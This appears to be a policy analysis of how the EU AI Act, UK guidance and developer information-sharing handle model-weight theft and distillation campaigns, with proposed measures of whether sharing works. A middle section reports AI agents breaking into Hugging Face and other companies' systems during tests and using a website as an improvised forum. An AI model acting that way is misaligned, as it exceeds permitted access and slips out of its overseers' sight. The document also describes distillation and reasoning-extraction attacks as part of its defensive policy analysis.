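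*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes two duties relevant to model theft. Developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

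The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, turns these duties under the EU AI Act into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. In 2025 xAI signed the chapter on safety and security although it is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta, a member, refused to sign the Code.

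Signatories agree to protect their models from unauthorised release, access and theft. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing devices and accounts among the measures. These measures mainly apply to people who could reach the developer's internal systems, and would do little about outside users who share a subscription, such as a team in Shanghai using Claude.

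The Code also sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

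If a developer discovers on 10 March that someone has copied its weights, it must send a first report by 15 March and an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If that happens on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.

The Act itself defines a serious incident by the other harms in the table and does not list cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report stolen weights until someone uses them to cause harm. That reading would be bad for public safety, because officials could do much less by then.

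### Does distillation count?

These rules fit adversarial distillation poorly. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions unauthorised access and model theft among the dangers developers should guard against. But its examples of what to secure are weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and someone who distils a model through false accounts takes none of these. The AI Office could still argue that using a false identity is unauthorised access, in which case adequate security might include reasonable checks on customers.

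The reporting duty applies less clearly to distillation. It covers serious incidents caused by the development or use of a model. A distiller does use the model, but the immediate damage is lost business, which would count under the Act only if a court accepted it as serious harm to property. A campaign that relied on stolen API keys might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but one that used paid accounts under invented names probably would not.

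Anthropic could probably have legally chosen not to tell the AI Office about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its service, whereas a signatory that had one weight file stolen would have five days to report it. Somebody might later use a copied model to help attack a power station, but the original developer would rarely know that its own model's outputs had contributed.

### The Commission's questions

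The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the Commission's questions to developers about cybersecurity and the physical protection of models. She said the main aim was to find out how developers prevent people or AI from stealing the model.

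The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of released models. Answers about monitoring could provide useful evidence on distillation, because a developer might describe its method for finding coordinated accounts. However, the developer might not mention any particular campaign.

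The number of developers that received the security questions is not public. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives a total of more than 30 companies, but Euractiv applies that figure to a separate set of questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the security questions did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them.

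These requests are binding. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. Breaking the Act's rules can cost a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

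Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests for information. The requests to the Chinese companies may be the most relevant to distillation, because developers have to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it covers data that other AI models generated. A full answer from Moonshot could name Claude as a source. A company that used false accounts to get the data is unlikely to volunteer this, but a false answer to the Commission would expose it to a fine in a market where it wants customers.

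### What companies have left out

The early evidence on compulsory reporting comes from incidents in which AI agents attacked other organisations during tests, rather than from model theft. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three companies' systems.

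Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). That was reasonably quick, and the Commission could not yet fine anybody. But it later decided that the information the companies had volunteered was insufficient and made formal requests, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report.

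Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two further cases that OpenAI did not report. In one, the company's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and independent researchers made this public in September. In the other, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face attack, which it did report, seems to be the worst of the three.

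A developer could read the words just as narrowly after a theft. If an intruder reached the server holding the weights but the logs did not show a large transfer, the developer might decide that no reportable theft had occurred. The AI Office would then miss an early warning that could have helped other companies check the same type of server.

Lawyers also dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to tests. It generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the European market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

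This dispute matters for weight theft because a developer's best model is often unreleased. If thieves copied it, the developer could claim that the Act did not apply. The Commission could answer that Recital 115 calls for protection throughout a model's life, where appropriate, but a recital cannot create a duty that is missing from the articles.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is far more than the five additional employees that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Model Theft Bill to require, but the unit also has to deal with biological weapons, loss of control and every other large-scale risk. Article 55 has the same gap as the Model Theft Bill, because it does not require the AI Office to warn other developers.

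### Cooperation in the United Kingdom

The British government mainly offers developers advice and testing. In November 2023, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, worked with CISA to publish guidelines on secure AI development. Agencies from 18 countries, including Japan and South Korea, endorsed them. More than two years before Anthropic's disclosure, the guidelines warned that attackers can reconstruct what a model does by acquiring its weights or by querying it through an application.

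The UK technology department's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code of practice based on these guidelines. The government adopted the code in January 2025 and kept it voluntary, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*. The code advises developers that offer an API to consider limiting how fast customers can query a model, partly to make reverse engineering harder.

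The AI Security Institute, part of the same department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. Its staff could measure how easily an attacker can extract a model's hidden reasoning, or compare a suspected copy with the original. Like CAISI in the United States, it would need a developer's help to see the accounts used in a campaign.

The NCSC and the Institute also take part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 to bring together officials, universities and companies. This research partnership is well suited to developing a better detector, but it isn't set up to take urgent reports. A developer that wants British help with 40 suspicious accounts would do better to contact the NCSC's incident staff. An American developer's lawyers may prefer to send the report through CISA so that the 2015 Act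 covers it.

### Following a campaign across borders

On 24 April 2026, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At the same time, it sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. Just Security argues that the United States needs allies' help to disrupt account suppliers outside China, and the Model Theft Bill would require a strategy for this.

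A reseller registered in Singapore might pay for 40 Claude accounts with cards from a Lithuanian payment company and send the requests through rented servers in Germany. Anthropic can close the accounts, but the payment company knows who funded the cards and the German host knows who rents the servers. European privacy law covers this information, and both companies would normally want a request from their own authorities before handing it over. The FBI can ask those authorities for help, but formal requests between countries often take months, and the host may delete its logs in weeks.

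A German official can do much more with a request to preserve one server's records from a specified period than with a general warning about DeepSeek. The request can be sent before anyone has decided who will receive the records. The State Department could ask each ally to name an office that accepts such requests at any hour, as many countries already do for other computer crimes.

Allies also have reasons to take part. Mistral, a French developer, sells access to closed models that somebody could distil, and European cloud companies may be hosting a reseller without knowing it. But governments that want cheap Chinese models may ask for better evidence than the public has seen. The September advisory, unlike the 2023 guidelines, came only from American agencies. They may not have asked anyone else to sign. A British or Japanese signature would still have made the advisory more convincing,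 provided those agencies had checked the evidence themselves.

### Compulsory reports or voluntary ones

The European and American approaches bring in different information.

| | Compulsory incident report | Binding request for information | Voluntary consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it brings in | Events above a legal threshold | Answers on the subjects officials choose | Campaigns, weak signals and opinions |
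| From whom | The developer | Any developer the law covers | Anyone willing, including cloud providers and academics |
| How fast | Days, once the developer accepts that the duty applies | By a deadline that officials set | Within hours or never |
| Likely omissions | Borderline events | Anything officials did not ask about | Whatever embarrasses the company |

The incidents involving AI agents are an unreliable guide to how candid developers will be about model theft, because in those cases the developer caused the harm. In a distillation campaign the developer is the victim, and OpenAI and Anthropic accused their competitors even though no law required them to. A company that lost its weights through poor security would also be a victim, but it would have much more to hide from customers and investors.

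There is a good argument for making reports of weight theft compulsory and leaving most distillation reports voluntary. Weight theft is likely to be rare and is fairly easy to define. A duty to report distillation would lead to too many false alarms and less sharing of weak signals, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

Mandatory reporting works less well if a report can be used against the company that sends it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template for incident reports makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office could still investigate whether a developer's security was adequate after the developer reports a theft.

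Australia's Department of Home Affairs has promised not to take enforcement action against transport companies that voluntarily report a security incident within 24 hours of learning about it, provided they also investigate and report the outcome within 21 days if the department asks. In ATSB (2022), the country's transport safety investigator describes compulsory reporting and a separate confidential scheme for voluntary reports. Its investigations are not meant to punish anyone, and it publishes its findings so that other operators can learn from them.

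The AI Office could try something similar for stolen weights. A developer that sent a first report within one day, instead of the five the Code allows, would not be fined for the weakness the thief exploited. A careless company might then treat quick reporting as a substitute for proper security, so the exemption should not cover weaknesses the developer already knew about and had not fixed.

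## Judging whether the exchange works

Whether it is compulsory or voluntary, an exchange of reports takes up its members' time and exposes some of their customers' data, so they need to know whether it makes copying models harder. They could largely judge this from five measures. The exchange's host could calculate most of them from records the members already keep, provided each report has a number and a time stamp.

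### Five measures and how to game them

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first warning | Hours between the sender's first alert and the moment another firm receives a sign it can search for | Date the detection from the end of the investigation, or send an early warning with nothing in it |
| Share of reports that led to action | Reports after which the recipient changed something, divided by all reports it received | Count opening the file as action |
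| Share of reports new to the recipient | Reports that exposed at least one account the recipient had not flagged, divided by all reports it received | Send long lists of doubtful accounts, some of which will always be new |
| False suspensions | Honest customers suspended because of a report, divided by everyone suspended because of one | Ignore appeals |
| Whether attackers stopped or moved | The campaign's traffic at every provider, before and after the accounts closed | Measure only your own service |

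The average delay in warning other firms leaves out campaigns they are never warned about. Suppose a company detects five campaigns and warns other firms about three of them, after one, two and three days. Its average delay is two days, even though it gave no warning about the other two campaigns. The host should instead publish the share of all detected campaigns for which another firm received a warning within, say, two days, which in this example is two out of five.

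It is more useful to track both whether the shared information was new to the recipient and whether the recipient acted on it than to track either alone. Suppose a payment hash from OpenAI matches 60 Google accounts, 45 of which Google had already flagged. The report exposed 15 new accounts, and if Google investigates them and closes 12, those 12 closures are a fair estimate of what the report added. The other 45 matches still have some value, since a second company's evidence may settle a doubtful case. A recipient that searches properly and finds nothing should record that separately, because the attacker may not use its service.

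False suspensions are the easiest of the five to hide. In *Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the developer of a chat app complains that OpenAI suspended the app's account for distillation and had not answered an appeal after four days. The complaint is unverified, but a company that counts only successful appeals as mistakes would record even a mistaken suspension as correct for as long as it left the appeal unanswered.

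A better method is to have someone who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of suspensions. If 6 out of 200 turn out to be mistakes, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1 to 6%. For a company that suspends 10,000 accounts a week, a 3% error rate would mean suspending 300 honest customers each week.

The rates that developers publish don't yet show whether the exchange works. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) that OpenAI's November account of its defences gives no rate for legitimate requests stopped by mistake. It describes Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% as a rate for requests, which is little help in judging how many suspended accounts belonged to legitimate users.

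Some harm to honest customers would not appear in a count of suspensions. 日本時事新聞 explains that when an app using GPT-6.2 edits the earlier part of a conversation, it loses the reasoning the model had saved after that point, which can make answers slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

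The most important measure is whether attackers stopped, which is also the hardest for one company to assess. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. But KultureGeek notes that Anthropic measured this on its own platform, without an independent audit, and that the attackers may be using other providers.

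| Exchanges per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A, which improved its defences | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Provider B, which did not | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Both | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |

Provider A could truthfully announce a 90% reduction even though the attackers lost only a third of their supply. The combined total could also fall for the wrong reason, for example because attackers had learned to hide better or started buying saved conversations.

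The number of banned accounts is an even worse measure. After Anthropic banned the accounts it disclosed in February, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. A company could ban more accounts every month while attackers collect just as many of its model's outputs.

### Why the number of reports is a poor measure

OpenAI could have described its July campaign in one report or in 15,000 reports covering one user each. The 15,000 reports would look more impressive in an annual summary but be much less useful to Google.

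A rise or fall in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. A rise could mean more attacks, better detection, or a member that has started reporting one case as several. A fall could mean that attackers have stopped trying or that members have stopped reporting. When the number of indicators in CISA's automated exchange rose tenfold, most of the increase was due to one company joining.

A count still helps the host of the exchange decide how many analysts to hire, but nobody should use it as a target.

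### The campaign OpenAI disclosed on 30 September

The July campaign to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning is one of the better documented cases, but even here an outsider can calculate few of the five measures. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* puts the earliest observed activity in the first week of July, and press reports based on the post date it to 1 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
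|---|---|
| 1 July | Earliest activity, at a low volume |
| Between 1 and 28 July | OpenAI detects the campaign |
| 24 and 25 July | Requests surge |
| By 28 July | OpenAI has "fully disrupted" the campaign |
| By 30 September | OpenAI has told the Frontier Model Forum and government channels |
| 30 September | OpenAI publishes its account |

The most important missing detail is the date of detection. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July. OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" could also mean that its analysts noticed the later surge and then found the 1 July activity in old logs. OpenAI took 27 days to stop the campaign on Johnson's reading, but only about four on the other, which would be quick.

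The time to first warning is even less certain, because the public record doesn't establish when OpenAI told other developers. OpenAI published 64 days after it had stopped the campaign. If it detected the activity on 1 July and told the Forum just before publishing, other developers waited three months, but if it told them during the surge, they may have had time to protect themselves.

Tom's Hardware reported on OpenAI's work with outside providers, which is the best public evidence that contact with another firm led to action. OpenAI did not give the number of accounts or the date. The reports don't mention any developer that found the same operators after a warning through the Forum.

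It is also unclear how much of the warning was new. The researchers who privately warned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about a related weakness had run their tests in early July. Anthropic then described a similar method in its September report and accused Moonshot of using it. Anthropic may have learned about the method from OpenAI, the researchers or its own logs. If it already knew about the method, OpenAI's description would not have been useful, but OpenAI's list of suspicious users still would have been.

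No published figure shows how many accounts were wrongly suspended. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 15,000 suspicious users it acted against or later reinstated.

An outsider also cannot tell whether the attackers moved elsewhere. "Fully disrupted" may mean only that this kind of request stopped on OpenAI's services. OpenAI's weekly action against suspected distillers rose markedly over the summer, which could reflect better detection, new attackers or the same attackers returning under other names.

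OpenAI says it is unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor, and it attributes only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. That is fairly cautious, but OpenAI has not published the cluster's size or any technical evidence for the link. It told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The concern is legitimate, since a detailed explanation could show the operators what had exposed them, but an auditor could check the evidence without publishing it.

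Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge, which therefore could not have contributed to the first version. The low-volume activity in early July came too late to contribute much. Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models earlier, but this campaign is poor evidence of that.

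### Did the sharing cause the improvement?

If Moonshot's next model improves much less than K3 did, the exchange among the Forum's members might be the reason, but several other things that happened in the same months could also explain it.

- Anthropic restricted what new API accounts could do with saved reasoning from 31 August.
- The United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November.
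- OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards on 17 November.
- OpenAI's new terms, in force since 20 November, require resellers that offer direct access to its models to get approval first.

Any of these could slow Moonshot down, but it could also have a disappointing training run. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so it would take a long time to tell a real slowdown from bad luck.

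Chip limits make the exchange especially hard to judge because they may affect both the quality of Chinese models and the number of distillation campaigns. Distillers still need chips, but developers that are short of them have more reason to distil, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* explains. Tighter limits could therefore produce weaker Chinese models and more distillation campaigns at the same time. The exchange would then appear to be working if judged only by the models, but failing if judged by the number of campaigns.

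A rival's continued progress would also not prove that the exchange was failing to protect American models, because the rival could be improving by other means. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* reports that sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model architecture for their progress. That explanation suits them, but nobody has shown that it is wrong.

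A large cut in the volume of copied data may also leave enough for some purposes. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen, Mediafax reports. A 99% cut to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February would leave 160,000. That may be too few to improve a leading model broadly, but it is many times more than those researchers used.

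A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. News of the developers' exchange came out on 6 April, and an Alibaba campaign against Anthropic ran from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026). The campaign used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions, according to CyberScoop, well above the total for the three February campaigns. The increase looks bad for the exchange, but the campaign might have been larger or lasted longer without it.

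### Comparisons that would help

The best comparison is between providers inside and outside the exchange that face the same campaign in the same weeks, because chip limits and the attackers' skill are then the same for both. For the Forum, xAI is the obvious outsider to compare with members.

| Exchanges lost in a typical campaign | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 400,000 | 100,000 |
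| Outsider | 400,000 | 300,000 |

The outsider's losses fell by 100,000 exchanges without any shared warnings, perhaps because safeguards improved everywhere. If the member's losses would have fallen by the same amount anyway, sharing reduced them by a further 200,000.

This estimate is too generous if attackers moved. Suppose 100,000 of the outsider's remaining 300,000 exchanges came from attackers that the member had driven away. Without the information exchange, each company would have lost 200,000, or 400,000 in total. With it, the member lost 100,000 and the outsider 300,000, which is the same total. The information exchange would have helped its member without reducing copying overall. The host therefore needs the outsider's figures as well as the members', and xAI would probably want warnings in return for providing them.

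Members also differ from outsiders in ways unrelated to sharing, such as how many investigators they employ. A test within one company avoids this problem. For example, if Google found 60 accounts that matched a report, it could close 54 and leave six, chosen at random, open with tight limits. If its ordinary detector took nine days to flag those six without using the report, the report probably saved about nine days on the others. Google would have to repeat this over many campaigns, because six accounts are too few for a reliable estimate and their operator may abandon them when the others close. It would also have to let the attacker collect some outputs from the accounts it left open.

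The exchange's effect on safeguards is easier to test. OpenAI advises other developers to save successful attacks and rerun them after each update, 日本時事新聞 reports. If OpenAI privately sends Google an attack that Google didn't know about, and its success rate on Gemini falls from 30% to 1% after a fix, it is reasonable to credit the exchange with most of that improvement.

Researchers could try to separate the exchange's effect on rival models from the effect of chip shortages by comparing progress across skills. A chip shortage should slow a developer's progress in most areas, while an exchange that blocks campaigns aimed at coding should mainly slow progress in coding. Researchers could also compare the six companies that US agencies accused with other Chinese developers under the same chip limits. Neither comparison would be conclusive, because a developer short of chips may choose to concentrate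 on coding, and the other developers may be distilling undetected.

### Signs that an exchange is failing

In a failing exchange, companies may send reports to the government and get nothing useful back. The host can check for this by counting how many reports received a match, a question or a correction within a week. A thank-you message shouldn't count. Companies may tolerate silence for a few months, particularly if they expect sanctions against the copier, but their investigators will eventually turn to other work.

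Warnings may also reach other members after the findings are public, or only shortly before. A member that tells the Forum on 29 September and publishes on 30 September can truthfully say it shared its findings first, but it gave the others only a day's notice. Quick action is possible, since KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins. A warning a week later won't help anyone catch those accounts, though it could still describe the operator's methods.

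If the same one or two firms write nearly all the reports, the exchange may stop working when one of them leaves or changes its lawyers. The host should recalculate the other measures without the largest contributor and see whether the results are still good. A member that sends few reports may have suffered fewer attacks rather than be free-riding, so the host should also compare what each member detected with what it sent. Outsiders can't make these checks for the Forum because it publishes no counts.

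An auditor with access to the members' records could judge on their behalf whether the exchange works. The auditor should choose campaigns at random from the companies' detection logs, because a list of reports sent would leave out every campaign that a company kept to itself. For each campaign, the auditor could establish when the first alert came, who received a warning and what they did with it. The exchange could then publish combined figures once a year without revealing which member had been slow.

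Developers could publish some of this without waiting for an auditor. OpenAI says it will soon describe another campaign it recently stopped, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI could include the dates of its first alert and of the first warning another company received, since neither would help a distiller much.
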